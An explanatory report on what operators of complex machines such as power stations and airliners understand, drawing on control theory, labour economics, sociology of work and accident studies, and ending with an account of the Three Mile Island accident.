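# Specialised operators of complex machines: what they understand, and when a machine could replace them

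## What does the operator of a complex machine do, and what is the claim about them?

An operator is a person who runs a machine or an industrial process while it is working. Examples include the control room staff of a power station, the pilots of an airliner and the dispatchers who keep an electricity grid in balance. The term excludes the engineers who designed the equipment, the technicians who repair it and the companies that own it. Operators of large plants mostly work at some distance from the equipment. In a nuclear power station, they watch pressure readings, valve lights and a list of alarms rather than the coolant or the fuel itself, and they act through switches or a keyboard.

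This arrangement has long worried writers on technology, who argue that complex machines push people into narrow jobs where they know little beyond their instruments, until nobody understands the whole. Some add that an automatic device could replace a person who only turns readings into actions. This argument combines several claims, and judging them requires a few terms from control engineering.

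### The control loop

A driver wants to hold a car at 100 kilometres an hour on a hilly road. She looks at the speedometer, compares the reading with 100, and presses or eases the accelerator. The car's speed changes, and she looks again. Engineers call the car the plant, meaning the machine or process under control. A sensor measures its speed, and the speedometer is the display, the instrument that shows the driver the plant's condition. The driver is the controller, the person or device that chooses the control actions. Each action changes the next reading, which she uses to choose her next action, so the arrangement forms a closed loop. The information that returns from the plant to the controller is called feedback.

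Nothing in the loop requires a human controller. Åström and Murray (2006), in *Feedback Systems*, a textbook, put sensing, computation and actuation at the centre of their subject, and one of their early examples is the cruise control that Chrysler introduced on its 1958 Imperial. A rule for such a device fits on one line. Let *e* be the desired speed minus the measured speed. A common rule then sets the throttle *u*, counted from its normal position on a flat road, at

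*u* = *k*ₚ · *e* + *k*ᵢ · ∫ *e* d*t*

where *k*ₚ and *k*ᵢ are fixed numbers that the designer chooses. The first term opens the throttle further the more the car falls below its target. On its own it would leave the car slightly slow on a long climb, because the extra throttle lasts only as long as some error remains. The second term adds up the error over time. It keeps growing while the car is slow, and so brings the speed back. At the top of the hill the sum is still large, and the car runs a little fast until the sum shrinks again. Åström and Murray describe the same sequence (slowdown, gradual recovery, small overshoot at the crest) as the behaviour that ordinary motorists came to know from these systems.

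A control policy is a rule that links what a controller has observed to what it does. People have control policies too, though most are unwritten.

The car also illustrates what engineers call a state, the set of quantities that, together with future inputs, determines what a system does next. Suppose the speedometer reads 100 at the crest of a hill and again ten minutes later on a long flat stretch. The car is about to speed up in the first case but will hold steady in the second, because the accumulated sum, which no dial on the dashboard shows, is different.

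Feedback makes ordinary reasoning about cause and effect unreliable. Åström and Murray point out that when two systems influence each other, an argument that starts from one soon leads back to it, so the analyst has to treat the pair as a whole. This is true even of a thermostat. Because heating systems respond with a delay, a good thermostat switches the heating off shortly before the room reaches the chosen temperature. Someone who examined only the switch would have trouble seeing why.

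### From manual to supervisory control

A driver with her foot on the pedal exercises manual control. Once she turns on cruise control, she chooses the speed, watches the road and takes over when traffic slows. This is supervisory control, in which automation runs the plant and a person sets goals, watches and intervenes. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, defines the term more strictly. One or more people set the initial conditions for a computer, monitor it, adjust it occasionally and receive information from it, while the computer closes the loop through its own sensors and effectors. The report also allows a broader form, in which the computer combines and transforms data before displaying them and works out detailed actions from the operator's general commands. The operator may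 then see neither the plant nor the raw measurements.

The change took several decades. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, divides the years from 1940 to 1985 into three fifteen-year phases. Researchers first studied displays and controls by themselves, then borrowed models from systems engineering to describe the entire loop, with the person as one element, and finally turned to computers that help the operator decide or carry out the decision. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), an early report from the last phase, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulators at different degrees of automation. Wickens, Hollands and colleagues (2015), in *Engineering Psychology and Human Performance*, credit it with the first scale of these degrees, whose ten levels run from full manual control to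 full automation. Modern aircraft and power plants, which Sheridan and Hennessy give as examples of supervisory control, lie in between.

A supervisor therefore does more than respond to a reading with a movement of the hand. Supervisors plan what the plant should do, instruct the automation, monitor it, diagnose trouble, step in when necessary, and learn from what happened. Sheridan and Hennessy conclude that a supervisory system can never be completely closed, because the person must remain able to set subgoals. They also admit that researchers at the time knew little about the strategies operators use, where errors come from, and function allocation, which is deciding which tasks go to people and which to machines. Government and industry were adopting the technology despite these gaps.

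A supervisor has to understand the automation as well as the machine. A driver who relies on cruise control, for example, has to anticipate the car and the device together, including the hidden sum. She also gets less practice at driving the car herself, a difficulty close to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the ironies of automation.

### Three kinds of knowledge

Understanding a machine can mean at least three things. A person may know how to operate it, which means knowing which action brings which result. She may be able to explain how parts such as a valve, a pump or a throttle work. Or she may know how the parts affect one another, well enough to predict what the whole machine will do. In this report, "overall understanding" means the last of these.

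The same car shows how a person can have one of these kinds of understanding without the others. Many drivers know which button sets the speed but not how it works. A mechanic may know exactly how the throttle actuator moves and still be puzzled by a complaint that the car runs fast at the top of hills, when every component passes its test. The car speeds up because the hill, the engine and the accumulated error affect each other over about half a minute, which can't be seen by inspecting any single part.

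People do not all acquire these kinds of knowledge in the same order. A driver who has never opened the bonnet may learn from experience to ease off shortly before the crest, which teaches her an interaction but no mechanism. Psychologists call her working idea of how the car behaves a mental model. Such a model can be good enough for prediction, and even for diagnosis, while being quite wrong about what is under the bonnet. So an operator's inability to explain a machine's physics is weak evidence that she does not understand its behaviour.

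### The claim in four parts

With these distinctions the old worry about operators comes apart into four statements:

1. Complex machines force the people who run them to specialise.
2. The specialist knows only the data that the displays show.
3. So nobody understands the whole.
4. A machine could replace an operator of this kind.

People usually make these claims together, but each can be true when the others are false. The first is that complex machines cause jobs to become specialised. Specialised jobs and complex machines do occur together, a pattern that the political theorist Langdon Winner took up in his account of social complexity, but an employer might also divide the work because narrow training is cheap.

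The second statement depends on the word "only". The driver in the example feels the car tilt, hears the engine labour and remembers the hill from last week, none of which the dashboard shows. Whether a control-room operator has comparable information is a question of fact.

The third statement is about everyone, including designers and maintainers, and it does not follow from the second. Operators might know nothing beyond their screens while an engineer could explain the entire plant. "Nobody" is also ambiguous. It may mean that no single person understands the whole system, which is easy to believe of a national electricity grid, or that no group of people could understand it by combining what they know, which is much harder to believe.

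The argument for replacement is that if an operator contributes only a control policy that maps displayed data to actions, then a device with the same data and policy will act the same way, and the person adds nothing. This is valid, but it requires that someone can write the policy down or a machine can learn it, and that the policy covers rare situations as well as daily ones. It is also in tension with the third statement. If no one understands the whole, it is unclear who could specify the replacement, unless good control does not require such understanding.

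### Early statements of the claim

Versions of the claim were in print well before the first computerised control room. Three of them are a short story, an argument and a forecast. None of the three authors studied operators at work, and none of the texts is evidence for any of the four statements.

The oldest source is a story, *The Machine Stops*, in which the English novelist E. M. Forster (1909) imagines humanity living underground, each person in a separate room, with a worldwide Machine supplying air, food, music and conversation. Every room contains the Book of the Machine, which gives instructions for every contingency and names the button to press. This is purely operating knowledge. An air-ship attendant can do nothing about a faulty blind that lets the sun into a passenger's cabin, because mending it is not her place. Forster writes that the better a man knew his own duties, the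 less he understood those of his neighbour, and that in all the world there was "not one who understood the monster as a whole". The "master brains" who once did had died, leaving full directions, and each of their successors had mastered a portion of them.

The breakdown that follows involves an interaction between parts. Music, bath water and beds fail in turn, and complaints go from one committee to another until the Committee of the Mending Apparatus admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. This dramatises the first and third statements, but Forster's explanation differs from that of later writers. He blames the desire for comfort and a growing reverence for the Machine, rather than complexity, the cause given in the first statement. Jonsson, in *Man is the Measure*, reads the story as one culture's anxiety about its growing dependence on machines in a time of rapid industrialisation.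 On this reading, the story is good evidence of what people feared in 1909 but provides none about what engine-room staff knew.

Half a century later, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and his example was a program that plays checkers. The simplest game-playing programs score each possible move using fixed weights for things like pieces gained and mobility. A learning program also reviews past games and adjusts the weights to fit the games that were won. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of learning, such programs could beat the people who had programmed them. He concluded that this technique leaves both the designer and the operator without an "effective understanding"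 of many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions.

In Forster's world, people lose their understanding of the machine by dividing it up and then forgetting it, whereas in Wiener's the designer never had that understanding, because learning set the machine's weights. Wiener granted that people may in principle come to understand any machine they build, but he worried that they might do so only after the damage was done. He argued that human action depends on feedback, so the power to switch a machine off is of little use to someone who lacks the information to know when to use it. He compared such a person to a patient with sound muscles who cannot stand up because they can no longer sense the position of their body.

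Wiener's account of the checkers programs was based on observation of real programs. He extended it to factories and weapons by analogy, and gave no case of an industrial operator who had lost track of a learning machine. He was cautious about replacement. He thought the brain would outdo the machine at some level for a long time, though that level might keep moving upwards. He also saw a practical obstacle for a machine that would learn to fight a nuclear war. It could learn only from war games, not real wars, and if the rules of the game misstated what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while losing everything else that mattered to the country.

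Donald Michael (1962), in *Cybernation*, extended the argument from machines to society. Michael, an American social scientist, coined his title word to cover automation and computers together, and he quoted Wiener's passage about designer and operator at length. His own passage on "The Inevitability of Ignorance" is about citizens and officials rather than machine operators. Michael argues that even if a government opened its data and computer programs to rival parties, most people would be unable to judge one program against another or say whether the policies based on them were sound. He expected that within twenty years most citizens would not understand the "cybernated" world they lived in, while a small and almost separate society of specialists would be comfortable with the advanced computers. This claim is weaker than the third statement, because it allows that some people would understand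 at least the computers.

Michael presented all this as a forecast for the next twenty years or so, and one of his stated assumptions was that social attitudes and goals would not change much. He came closest to discussing actual operators when he wrote about jobs. He reported that automatic lifts had already displaced 40,000 lift operators in New York, which shows that the job could be automated but not what those operators had known. In services generally, he expected machines to take over routine, predefined tasks. He thought designers would automate the building trades by changing the buildings so that machines could put them up, rather than by inventing a machine for each of the builders' existing tasks. Electronics firms had done something similar when they adopted printed circuits, which removed most of the wiring. These examples complicate the fourth statement, because a machine that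 takes over a job in this way does not have to copy anything the worker knew.

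## Why do complex machines need specialised operators?

The claim that a complex machine forces its operators to specialise means that nobody could run it well otherwise. Economists have mostly defended a weaker claim, that a team of specialists produces more than the same number of generalists. Their argument distinguishes the features of a machine that make jobs narrower from those that make them broader.

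### What specialisation gains and what it costs

Adam Smith held that the size of the market limits the division of labour. In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1994, first published in 1992), Becker and Murphy argue that the cost of coordinating specialists usually limits it sooner. They use Smith's own example, the pin factory. England had several pin factories, which could have merged and divided the work further if market size had been the only limit.

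In their model, making a product takes a continuous range of tasks, and the slowest task limits output, so a team has to cover them all. A team of *n* identical workers splits the range equally, so each does 1/*n* of it. Someone with fewer tasks has more time for each, and can spend part of that time getting better at it. Output per worker, *B*, therefore rises with *n*. It also rises with *H*, the general knowledge workers bring to the job, because people who know more gain more from an hour of training.

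Larger teams have costs as well. Members shirk when their own share of the output is small, people with indispensable tasks hold out for better terms, and specialists mislead one another or fail to fit their work together. If *C*(*n*) stands for these costs per worker, net output per worker is

*y* = *B*(*H*, *n*) − *C*(*n*)

and the best team size is the one at which a further member would add as much to *C* as to *B*.

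Becker and Murphy also give the two functions a specific form, *B* = *A* · *H*ᵞ · *n*ᶿ and *C* = λ · *n*ᵝ. Here *A* is the level of technology, γ and θ measure how strongly output responds to knowledge and to specialisation, λ sets the level of coordination costs, and β, which has to be larger than θ, sets how fast they climb. The best team size is then

*n*\* = (θ · *A* · *H*ᵞ / (β · λ))^(1/(β − θ))

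As an example with invented numbers, suppose θ is ½ and β and λ are both 1. If the knowledge factor, *A* · *H*ᵞ, is 6, net output per worker is 6√*n* − *n*.

| Team size *n* | Each worker's share of the tasks | Gain *B* (factor 6) | Cost *C* | Net output (factor 6) | Net output (factor 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | 6 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 12 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 9 | 1/9 | 18 | 9 | **9** | 15 |
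| 16 | 1/16 | 24 | 16 | 8 | **16** |
| 25 | 1/25 | 30 | 25 | 5 | 15 |

Net output peaks at nine workers, each doing a ninth of the tasks. If knowledge grows until the factor is 8, the peak moves to sixteen workers, each doing a sixteenth. Operators therefore gain from specialising more narrowly when a machine draws on more knowledge.

But a complex machine may also be harder to divide among people. If the knowledge factor is 8 and λ doubles to 2, the best team shrinks from nine members to four. In this model, complexity can make the best team larger or smaller, and a machine whose parts interact strongly may need operators with broader jobs.

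Becker and Murphy observe that most paediatricians don't specialise in a single childhood disease, because parents often don't know what is wrong and would have to visit several specialists to find out. Paediatricians do specialise in cancer and liver disease, which take a great deal of knowledge to detect and treat. A shift supervisor with an unexplained alarm is in much the same position as the parents. Someone has to know enough about the whole plant to guess where the problem is before calling the right specialist.

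The historical record fits the model fairly well. Becker and Murphy report that probably no more than 15 per cent of physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75 per cent in the United States by the time they wrote. British engineers founded a civil engineering institution in 1818 and separate societies for mechanical engineers in 1847, electrical engineers in 1871 and automobile engineers in 1906. Yet the paper also notes that American physicians specialise much more than Canadian and Western European ones, who have access to the same medical science, so the amount of available knowledge evidently leaves much of the difference in specialisation unexplained.

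The model is also limited in what it can explain about employers, because it assumes that teams are efficient. Becker and Murphy consider this a good approximation in competitive markets, but anyone who starts from it will read every narrow job as productive, including those that a manager made narrow for some other reason.

### Why a partial view is often enough

In his 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity*, the American social scientist Herbert Simon proposed an explanation for how people can run a machine while ignoring most of it. He argued that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that the interactions within their parts are much stronger than the interactions between them.

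Simon's example was a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between its rooms let a little heat through, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ from one another. The whole building takes several days to reach one temperature.

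A small version shows where the two time scales come from. Take two rooms of two cubicles each. Every cubicle exchanges heat with its neighbour through the partition at a rate *a*, and with one cubicle in the other room at a much lower rate *b*. Its temperature *T* then changes according to

d*T*/d*t* = *a* · (*T*neighbour − *T*) + *b* · (*T*across − *T*)

The gap between the two rooms' average temperatures therefore shrinks in proportion to e^(−2*bt*), while differences inside a room die away at least as fast as e^(−2*at*). If *a* is 1 per hour and *b* is 0.01 per hour, a gap between neighbouring cubicles halves in about 21 minutes and a gap between the rooms in about 35 hours. If the room next door is ten degrees warmer, it raises this room's temperature by roughly a tenth of a degree over the next hour.

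Simon concluded from cases like this that each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run. In the long run, it depends on them only through some aggregate, such as the other room's average temperature. Someone in charge of one room could therefore ignore the rest of the building for a shift, and could plan for the week using only the average temperature next door. Similarly, a boiler operator could work from the total demand for steam without knowing which departments are using it.

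This is a strong argument for specialised operators, and it makes their ignorance of the whole machine seem much less alarming. But the argument depends on how well the machine's parts are separated from one another.

### When the parts interact

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied systems in which that separation fails. He developed his theory of normal accidents, published in 1984, from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* describes the theory's two variables. A system has complex interactions when small failures can combine in ways that designers, procedures and training did not anticipate. A system is tightly coupled when a failure spreads quickly because the process can't be delayed, the steps have a fixed order and supplies, equipment or staff have little slack.

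A dam is tightly coupled, but its failures are easy to understand. A university has many unexpected interactions, but it is loosely coupled, so it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or withdraw a bad decision. A fault in the middle of an assembly line doesn't interact unexpectedly with another near the end. Perrow places nuclear power stations at the far corner of his chart, where interactions are complex and coupling is tight, with chemical plants in the same region.

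Designers of chemical plants can deliberately give up near-decomposability to save fuel, by using waste heat from one stage to warm another. In Simon's building, this would be like replacing an insulating wall with a heat exchanger. Ohio University's *Book Review Normal Accidents* explains that when such an exchanger fails, it disturbs both stages at once and leaves the operators with two sets of symptoms mixed together. An operator trained on only one stage would recognise at most half of the symptoms.

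Even in such plants, most interactions are simple. According to the Ohio University review, the share might be 90 per cent in the systems most prone to these accidents and 99 per cent in safer ones. The review also gives Perrow's estimates for American nuclear power, where operators filed about 3,000 event reports a year. He counted a tenth of the events as accidents rather than minor incidents, and perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of those accidents as unexpected combinations of failures, or 15 to 30 a year across the industry. Specialists who know only their own part can go for years without meeting a case in which that gap in their knowledge matters.

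Perrow thought specialisation itself made such cases harder to handle. People in simpler systems tend to have less specialised jobs, as the Ohio University review puts it, so they can fill in for one another, understand one another's work and notice interactions when they occur. Specialised staff are less aware of how the parts depend on each other. If Perrow is right, the plants with the most hidden interactions also employ the people least likely to spot them. He based his view on studies of accidents in many industries, which are suggestive, but he did not compare similar plants with broad and narrow jobs.

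The theory also qualifies the idea that nobody sees the whole system. According to *Accidents, Normal*, only the top levels of a tightly coupled system have a complete view of its state, but only operators at the lower levels can make sense of an unexpected interaction between small failures. The first is a reason to centralise decisions and the second is a reason to leave them to the operators. It is difficult, and perhaps impossible, for an organisation to do both.

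An electricity grid doesn't fit neatly into either Simon's or Perrow's account. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018), an abrupt change in generation or load in Atlanta can show up in frequency measurements in Albany, so the regions of a grid aren't independent even in the short run. But frequency is also an aggregate of the kind Simon described, because it reflects the balance of supply and demand across the whole network. A dispatcher who sees it fall knows that generation is short but not where the problem began. Coupling also loosens when demand is low, according to the magazine, because one source of electricity can then replace another.

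Critics accept much of Perrow's diagnosis but not his conclusion that such accidents are inevitable. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) consider his theory unnecessarily pessimistic. They also criticise the rival school, which studies high-reliability organisations that run hazardous systems with few accidents. Perrow himself accepted that engineers can simplify a system. Jet engines have fewer complex interactions than the piston engines they replaced, and separation rules and narrow routes loosened the coupling in air traffic control. Canada's CANDU reactors are reportedly more forgiving than American designs but considerably less efficient. Owners and engineers chose some of the complexity that operators have to deal with, often to save money.

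### Winner and the whole that nobody comprehends

Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, had already made an argument similar to Perrow's, but about society as a whole rather than particular plants. In his account, technical work advances by breaking things into pieces and recombining them. The public receives the finished product, while the knowledge behind it stays with the specialists who made it. Each person therefore knows one or a few things very well but cannot explain, repair or even operate most of the devices their life depends on. Winner calls the resulting web of specialised activities *manifest social complexity*, and says its connections as a whole are "no longer comprehensible to anyone". People cope by trusting that other specialists know what they are doing, an attitude he calls basically religious rather than scientific.

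He contrasts this with complexity hidden in electronics. When a computer takes over banking or travel reservations, connections that a person used to handle at every step move inside a device, where they are as intricate as before but no longer handled by anyone.

Hiding a machine's complexity makes the machine harder to understand, as Winner argues, but it can also reduce the number of specialists. When automation took over much of the flight engineer's work, airlines cut the post and left two pilots to run the aircraft. The airliner had become more complex inside, while its crew had become less specialised. Greater complexity in a machine therefore doesn't always lead to a finer division of labour among its operators.

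Winner discusses a passage in which Lenin claims that capitalism has reduced the accounting and control needed to run an economy to watching, recording and issuing receipts. Since anyone who could read, write and do basic arithmetic could manage that, Lenin expected the division between administrators and workers to lose its justification after the revolution. Winner concedes that some supposedly expert positions require little special knowledge, and that some technologies simplify manual work and the handling of information. But he thinks it absurd to infer a general trend towards simplification. He argues that the more sophisticated the technology, the more specialised functions nearly every enterprise needs, and that linking them together adds further complexity.

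Lenin and Winner are partly addressing different questions. Lenin's claim is about how hard each task is, while Winner's is about how many separate functions there are. Both would be right about a plant in which fifty people each watch one gauge. The jobs there would be narrow without being difficult, so the need for deep knowledge would not explain why they are narrow.

Winner anticipated the objection that society gets along well without anyone understanding all of it. The political scientist Charles Lindblom had argued that decision makers need only compare small departures from existing policy, because every important interest has some agency watching over it. Winner asks what ensures that these separate adjustments add up to something good, and points to modern cities, where they often haven't. Simon's idea gives a partial answer. Small local adjustments are fairly safe where the parts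 are nearly independent, but risky where one agency's solution affects what another agency is responsible for.

He was also sceptical of attempts to restore the overview. The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy had hoped that a general theory of systems would reunite the sciences by finding principles common to physical, biological and social systems. By Bertalanffy's own account, training systems scientists had turned the theory into another academic specialty.

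Winner's argument is weak evidence about operators because it concerns citizens surrounded by thousands of unrelated technologies, and no one could be expected to understand them all. There is far less to understand in a power station, and a company can assemble people who between them know how it works.

### Whether the machine or the employer divides the work

Braverman (1974) argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* that employers decide how to divide work between operators largely in their own interest. He drew on an argument about wages by the nineteenth-century mathematician Charles Babbage. An employer who needs one person to do a whole skilled job must pay the skilled rate for all of it, including the easy parts. An employer who splits the job can pay that rate only for the difficult part and hire cheaper labour for the rest. This gives a firm a reason to divide work even if nobody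 becomes more productive.

The other half of Braverman's argument was about control over workers. Once managers and engineers do the planning, workers carry out instructions and lose the knowledge that would let them argue about how to do the job or how long it should take. *The raw material of exploitation* (Greene, 2015) describes the resulting work as specified by management down to the smallest detail and so simple that anyone can do it. Braverman followed Marx in tracing these changes to the accumulation of capital, which keeps transforming the way people work.

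Braverman's best example here is the numerically controlled machine tool, which cuts metal according to a coded program. A skilled machinist could write the program and then run the machine. Braverman saw no practical obstacle to this, but found that firms nearly always gave the programming to an office and left a less skilled person to tend the machine. The job could have been broad or narrow with the same tool and product, so this example is much stronger evidence of a management choice than the mere existence of narrow factory jobs.

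Some critics have accused Braverman of nostalgia for craft work. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) points out that he had already answered this objection in his introduction, and it doesn't affect the machine-tool example. Evidence that separate programmers made far better parts would be more damaging, because the gains would then justify dividing the work in the way Becker and Murphy describe. His explanation and theirs can also both be true of the same factory.

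Robert Blauner, an American sociologist, had reached a more hopeful conclusion ten years earlier. His 1964 book *Alienation and freedom* (abstract at For Work / Against Work) compared printers, textile workers, car workers and chemical operators. Car workers on the assembly line repeated one small operation at a speed set by the line. Chemical operators looked after a whole section of a continuous process, moved around it, and shared responsibility for it with a crew. Blauner found that the chemical operators had a wider view of production than the assembly workers and felt less powerless. In Graham Knight's summary of the thesis, mechanisation first divides labour into repetitive tasks, and automation then reunites those tasks inside the machine and turns the worker into a technical supervisor.

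If Blauner was right, a more advanced machine can broaden the operator's job, which contradicts the simple version of the claim. But his evidence was thin, because many of his comparisons relied on a 1947 opinion survey of factory workers. In his *Dissent* review, *Alienation And Factory Workers*, Hausknecht called the data tricky, though he thought Blauner handled them well. Braverman was harsher about the general enthusiasm for chemical operators. He complained that observers saw clean work with instruments and charts and assumed it required technical knowledge, without asking whether reading a dial is much harder than telling the time.

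They disagree partly because they compare the operator with different workers. A chemical operator has a broad job compared with an assembly worker who fits the same part all day, but may have lost a good deal compared with a craftsman who plans a piece of work and carries it through. Jon Shepard compared all three kinds of worker, studying craftsmen and assembly-line workers from the car industry and monitors from oil refineries. He assumed that the monitors were responsible for a larger share of the production process than the assembly workers. One of his measures, "meaninglessness", was a worker's failure to see how his own job related to other jobs in the organisation. This is more relevant here than general job satisfaction, but a refinery monitor could see clearly how the jobs fit together without being able to predict what the refinery will do.

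A field experiment in Norway in the 1960s suggests how much choice there is in dividing up the work of running a given plant. *Socio-Technical Approach to Problems of Process Control* (Engelstad, 2022), the online reissue of a much older paper, describes the experiment, which took place in the chemical pulp department of a paper mill. Employers and trade unions sponsored it together. The researchers blamed the fragmentation of tasks and bureaucracy in modern industry for a growing mismatch between what the technology required of people and what people needed from their work. They set out to redesign the jobs, and trained operators to cover more than one station. The pulping process did not dictate the boundaries between those stations.

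These studies cannot show whether control-room jobs have since become narrower or broader, because they all describe work from before the modern screen-based control room. La Vie des idées (2023) credits Braverman with showing that optimism about new technology hides a degradation of work that continues in this century, but that judgement is about work in general. An operator who now supervises three units from one desk has a broader job than before by Blauner's standard, but by Braverman's may only have more dials to read.

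## How much does an operator know beyond what the displays show?

An operator who supervises three units from one desk sees more data than a worker who tends a single gauge. How much more he knows about the plant depends on what the instruments measure and what he can infer from them. Operators may know more than their displays show, because they remember, reason and talk to colleagues, or less, because they overlook or misread some of the data.

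### From the plant to the screen

The operator sees only the last of several stages that produce a reading. First, a sensor responds to a real quantity in the plant, such as the height of the water in a tank, or to something that usually goes with it. A circuit or computer then turns the sensor's signal into a number, a light or an alarm, and the display shows it among many others.

Sensors can respond to more than the quantity they are supposed to measure. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Command and Control* describes a leak at a nuclear plant in which a relief valve stuck open and reactor coolant flowed into a tank. A float in the tank measured the level, which had stood at 52 per cent. The inflow raised the pressure in the tank from about 20 pounds per square inch to more than 260, which pushed the float down, so the gauge read minus 9 per cent while the tank was taking in water. The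 operators took about three hours to recognise that the reactor was losing coolant, and then only ten minutes to take the steps that stopped the leak. They would have had even less reason to doubt the gauge if it had falsely read 40 per cent, because that level is possible.

Errors can also enter during computation, even when every sensor works. In December 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 flew into a mountain near Cali, in Colombia. The aviation journalist Learmount reports that flight computer software names waypoints by a different convention from the one on pilots' charts. The crew entered R to select a beacon that their chart marked with that letter, but the computer's database used R for another beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards it. The computer had the right position for both beacons.

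The form of a display can hide a change even when the numbers are right. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994), a review of research on accidents, reconstructs the screen that flight controllers saw before, during and after the explosion on the Apollo 13 moon mission, and plots the pressure in the oxygen tank over the same seconds. The pressure's rise and collapse are easy to see on the plot, but on the screen they appeared as a few changing digits on a page full of figures.

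Comparing readings can expose some of these errors. Nuclear Engineering International describes a program called PEANO, tested on three months of data from 55 signals at an American reactor. The program learns how the signals normally vary together, then predicts each one and shows how far the actual reading differs from its prediction. After technicians recalibrated a steam flow sensor while the plant was running, the mismatch for that sensor was well within the expected error. An experienced operator does something similar when she distrusts a gauge because two others contradict it.

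### What a reading reveals over time

Control engineers call a system observable if someone who knows its equations and inputs can work out its state from the displayed readings over a period of time. The mathematician Rudolf Kalman introduced the idea around 1960. A pair of leaking tanks can illustrate it.

Each tank drains at a rate proportional to its contents, and the display shows only the total. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the contents, *k*₁ and *k*₂ the drain rates per minute, and *y* the displayed total, then

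d*x*₁/d*t* = −*k*₁ · *x*₁,  d*x*₂/d*t* = −*k*₂ · *x*₂,  *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂

If the display reads 10, the tanks might hold 5 each, or one might hold 9 and the other 1. A single reading can't distinguish these cases.

If both tanks lose the same fraction of their liquid each minute, the total falls by that fraction too, however the liquid is divided. Starting levels of (5, 5) and (9, 1) therefore produce identical readings for ever. The division between the tanks is unobservable, so someone who sees only the total cannot work it out by watching longer, paying closer attention or gaining experience.

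Now suppose the first tank drains at 0.1 times its contents per minute and the second at 0.3 times its contents. With 5 in each, the total starts to fall at 0.1 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.0 a minute. With 9 in the first and 1 in the second, it starts to fall at 0.1 × 9 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.2 a minute.

| Minutes | Equal rates (0.1), either starting point | Rates 0.1 and 0.3, starting from (5, 5) | Rates 0.1 and 0.3, starting from (9, 1) |
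|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 8.9 |
| 5 | 6.1 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 3.4 |

An operator who knows the two drainage rates can calculate how much each tank holds from the total on the one dial and how fast it is falling. If the total is *y* and it is falling at *r* a minute, the second tank holds (*r* − 0.1 · *y*) / 0.2 and the first holds the rest. When the total is 10, a fall of 2.0 a minute means the tanks hold 5 each, and a fall of 1.2 means the first holds 9 and the second holds 1.

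In practice, the calculation also depends on the quality of the gauge. If the rates were 0.10 and 0.11, the two cases would still differ, but the readings would never be more than about 0.14 apart. A display that rounds to whole numbers would hide most of that difference.

A wrong model does more damage than a coarse gauge. Suppose the tanks really hold 9 and 1, but the operator has the drain rates the wrong way round and thinks the first tank is the fast one. She sees the total fall at 1.2 a minute, does the same calculation, and concludes that the first tank holds 1 and the second 9. Every later reading will match her prediction exactly, so the display will never correct her, and she will probably grow more confident as her predictions keep coming true.

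An operator's knowledge of a plant comes from data, the plant's history and a model of how it behaves. Similarly, a driver using cruise control can expect the car to speed up at the crest of a hill if she remembers the climb and knows how the device behaves. An operator with good data and a poor model can be worse off than one with a few crude instruments and a good model.

### Three Mile Island

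The best-known case of operators with a misleading model is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, which prompted Perrow's theory. At four in the morning on 28 March, the main pumps that fed water to the second reactor's steam generators stopped. The steam generators normally carried heat away from the reactor's coolant, water under enough pressure to stay liquid at about 300 °C. The coolant grew hotter and its pressure rose. Within seconds a relief valve opened to let some of it out, and the reactor shut down automatically. Thirteen seconds after the pumps stopped, the pressure had fallen far enough for the valve to close, but it stuck open, and coolant escaped through it for the next two hours and twenty-two minutes.

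A light on the control panel was lit while the control system sent power to open the valve and went off when the system cut the power. It went off at the right moment, and the operators concluded that the valve was shut. But the panel had no light for the valve's actual position, and the operators had mistaken a command to the valve for a measurement of its position.

Meanwhile the backup pumps for the steam generators had started, but someone had left two valves in their pipes closed. A maintenance tag covered one of the lights that would have shown this. Eight minutes passed before an operator noticed and opened the valves.

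The most harmful reading came from the pressuriser, a tall tank connected to the cooling circuit, with water at the bottom and steam above it. The plant had no gauge for the water level in the reactor vessel, so operators used the level in the pressuriser to judge how much water the whole circuit held. This works well while the rest of the circuit is full of liquid. But with the relief valve open, the pressure dropped until water elsewhere in the circuit began to boil, and the steam pushed water into the pressuriser, so its level rose while the circuit was losing coolant.

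Instructors had taught the operators never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because without the steam cushion they could lose control of the pressure. When emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the circuit, the operators saw the pressuriser level climbing, so they switched off one pump and cut back the flow from the other. This would have been sensible if the level had meant what they thought it did.

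Some of the evidence the operators needed was on the instruments. Water at 300 °C boils once the pressure falls below about 86 times atmospheric pressure, and the panel showed both temperature and pressure. Anyone who compared the two figures with a steam table could have worked out that the coolant was boiling and that the pressuriser level no longer meant much. The pipe beyond the relief valve was also hot, but the valve had been leaking for some time and the operators had grown used to high readings there. A gauge on the tank that collected the escaping coolant would have been another clue, but it was out of sight on the back of the control panel.

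More than a hundred alarms sounded in the first few minutes, and there was no way to silence the unimportant ones. The printer that recorded them fell more than two and a half hours behind. At 6:22 a supervisor who had come in for the next shift had someone close a second valve, in line with the first, which stopped the leak. By then part of the reactor core had been without water, and about half of the core eventually melted.

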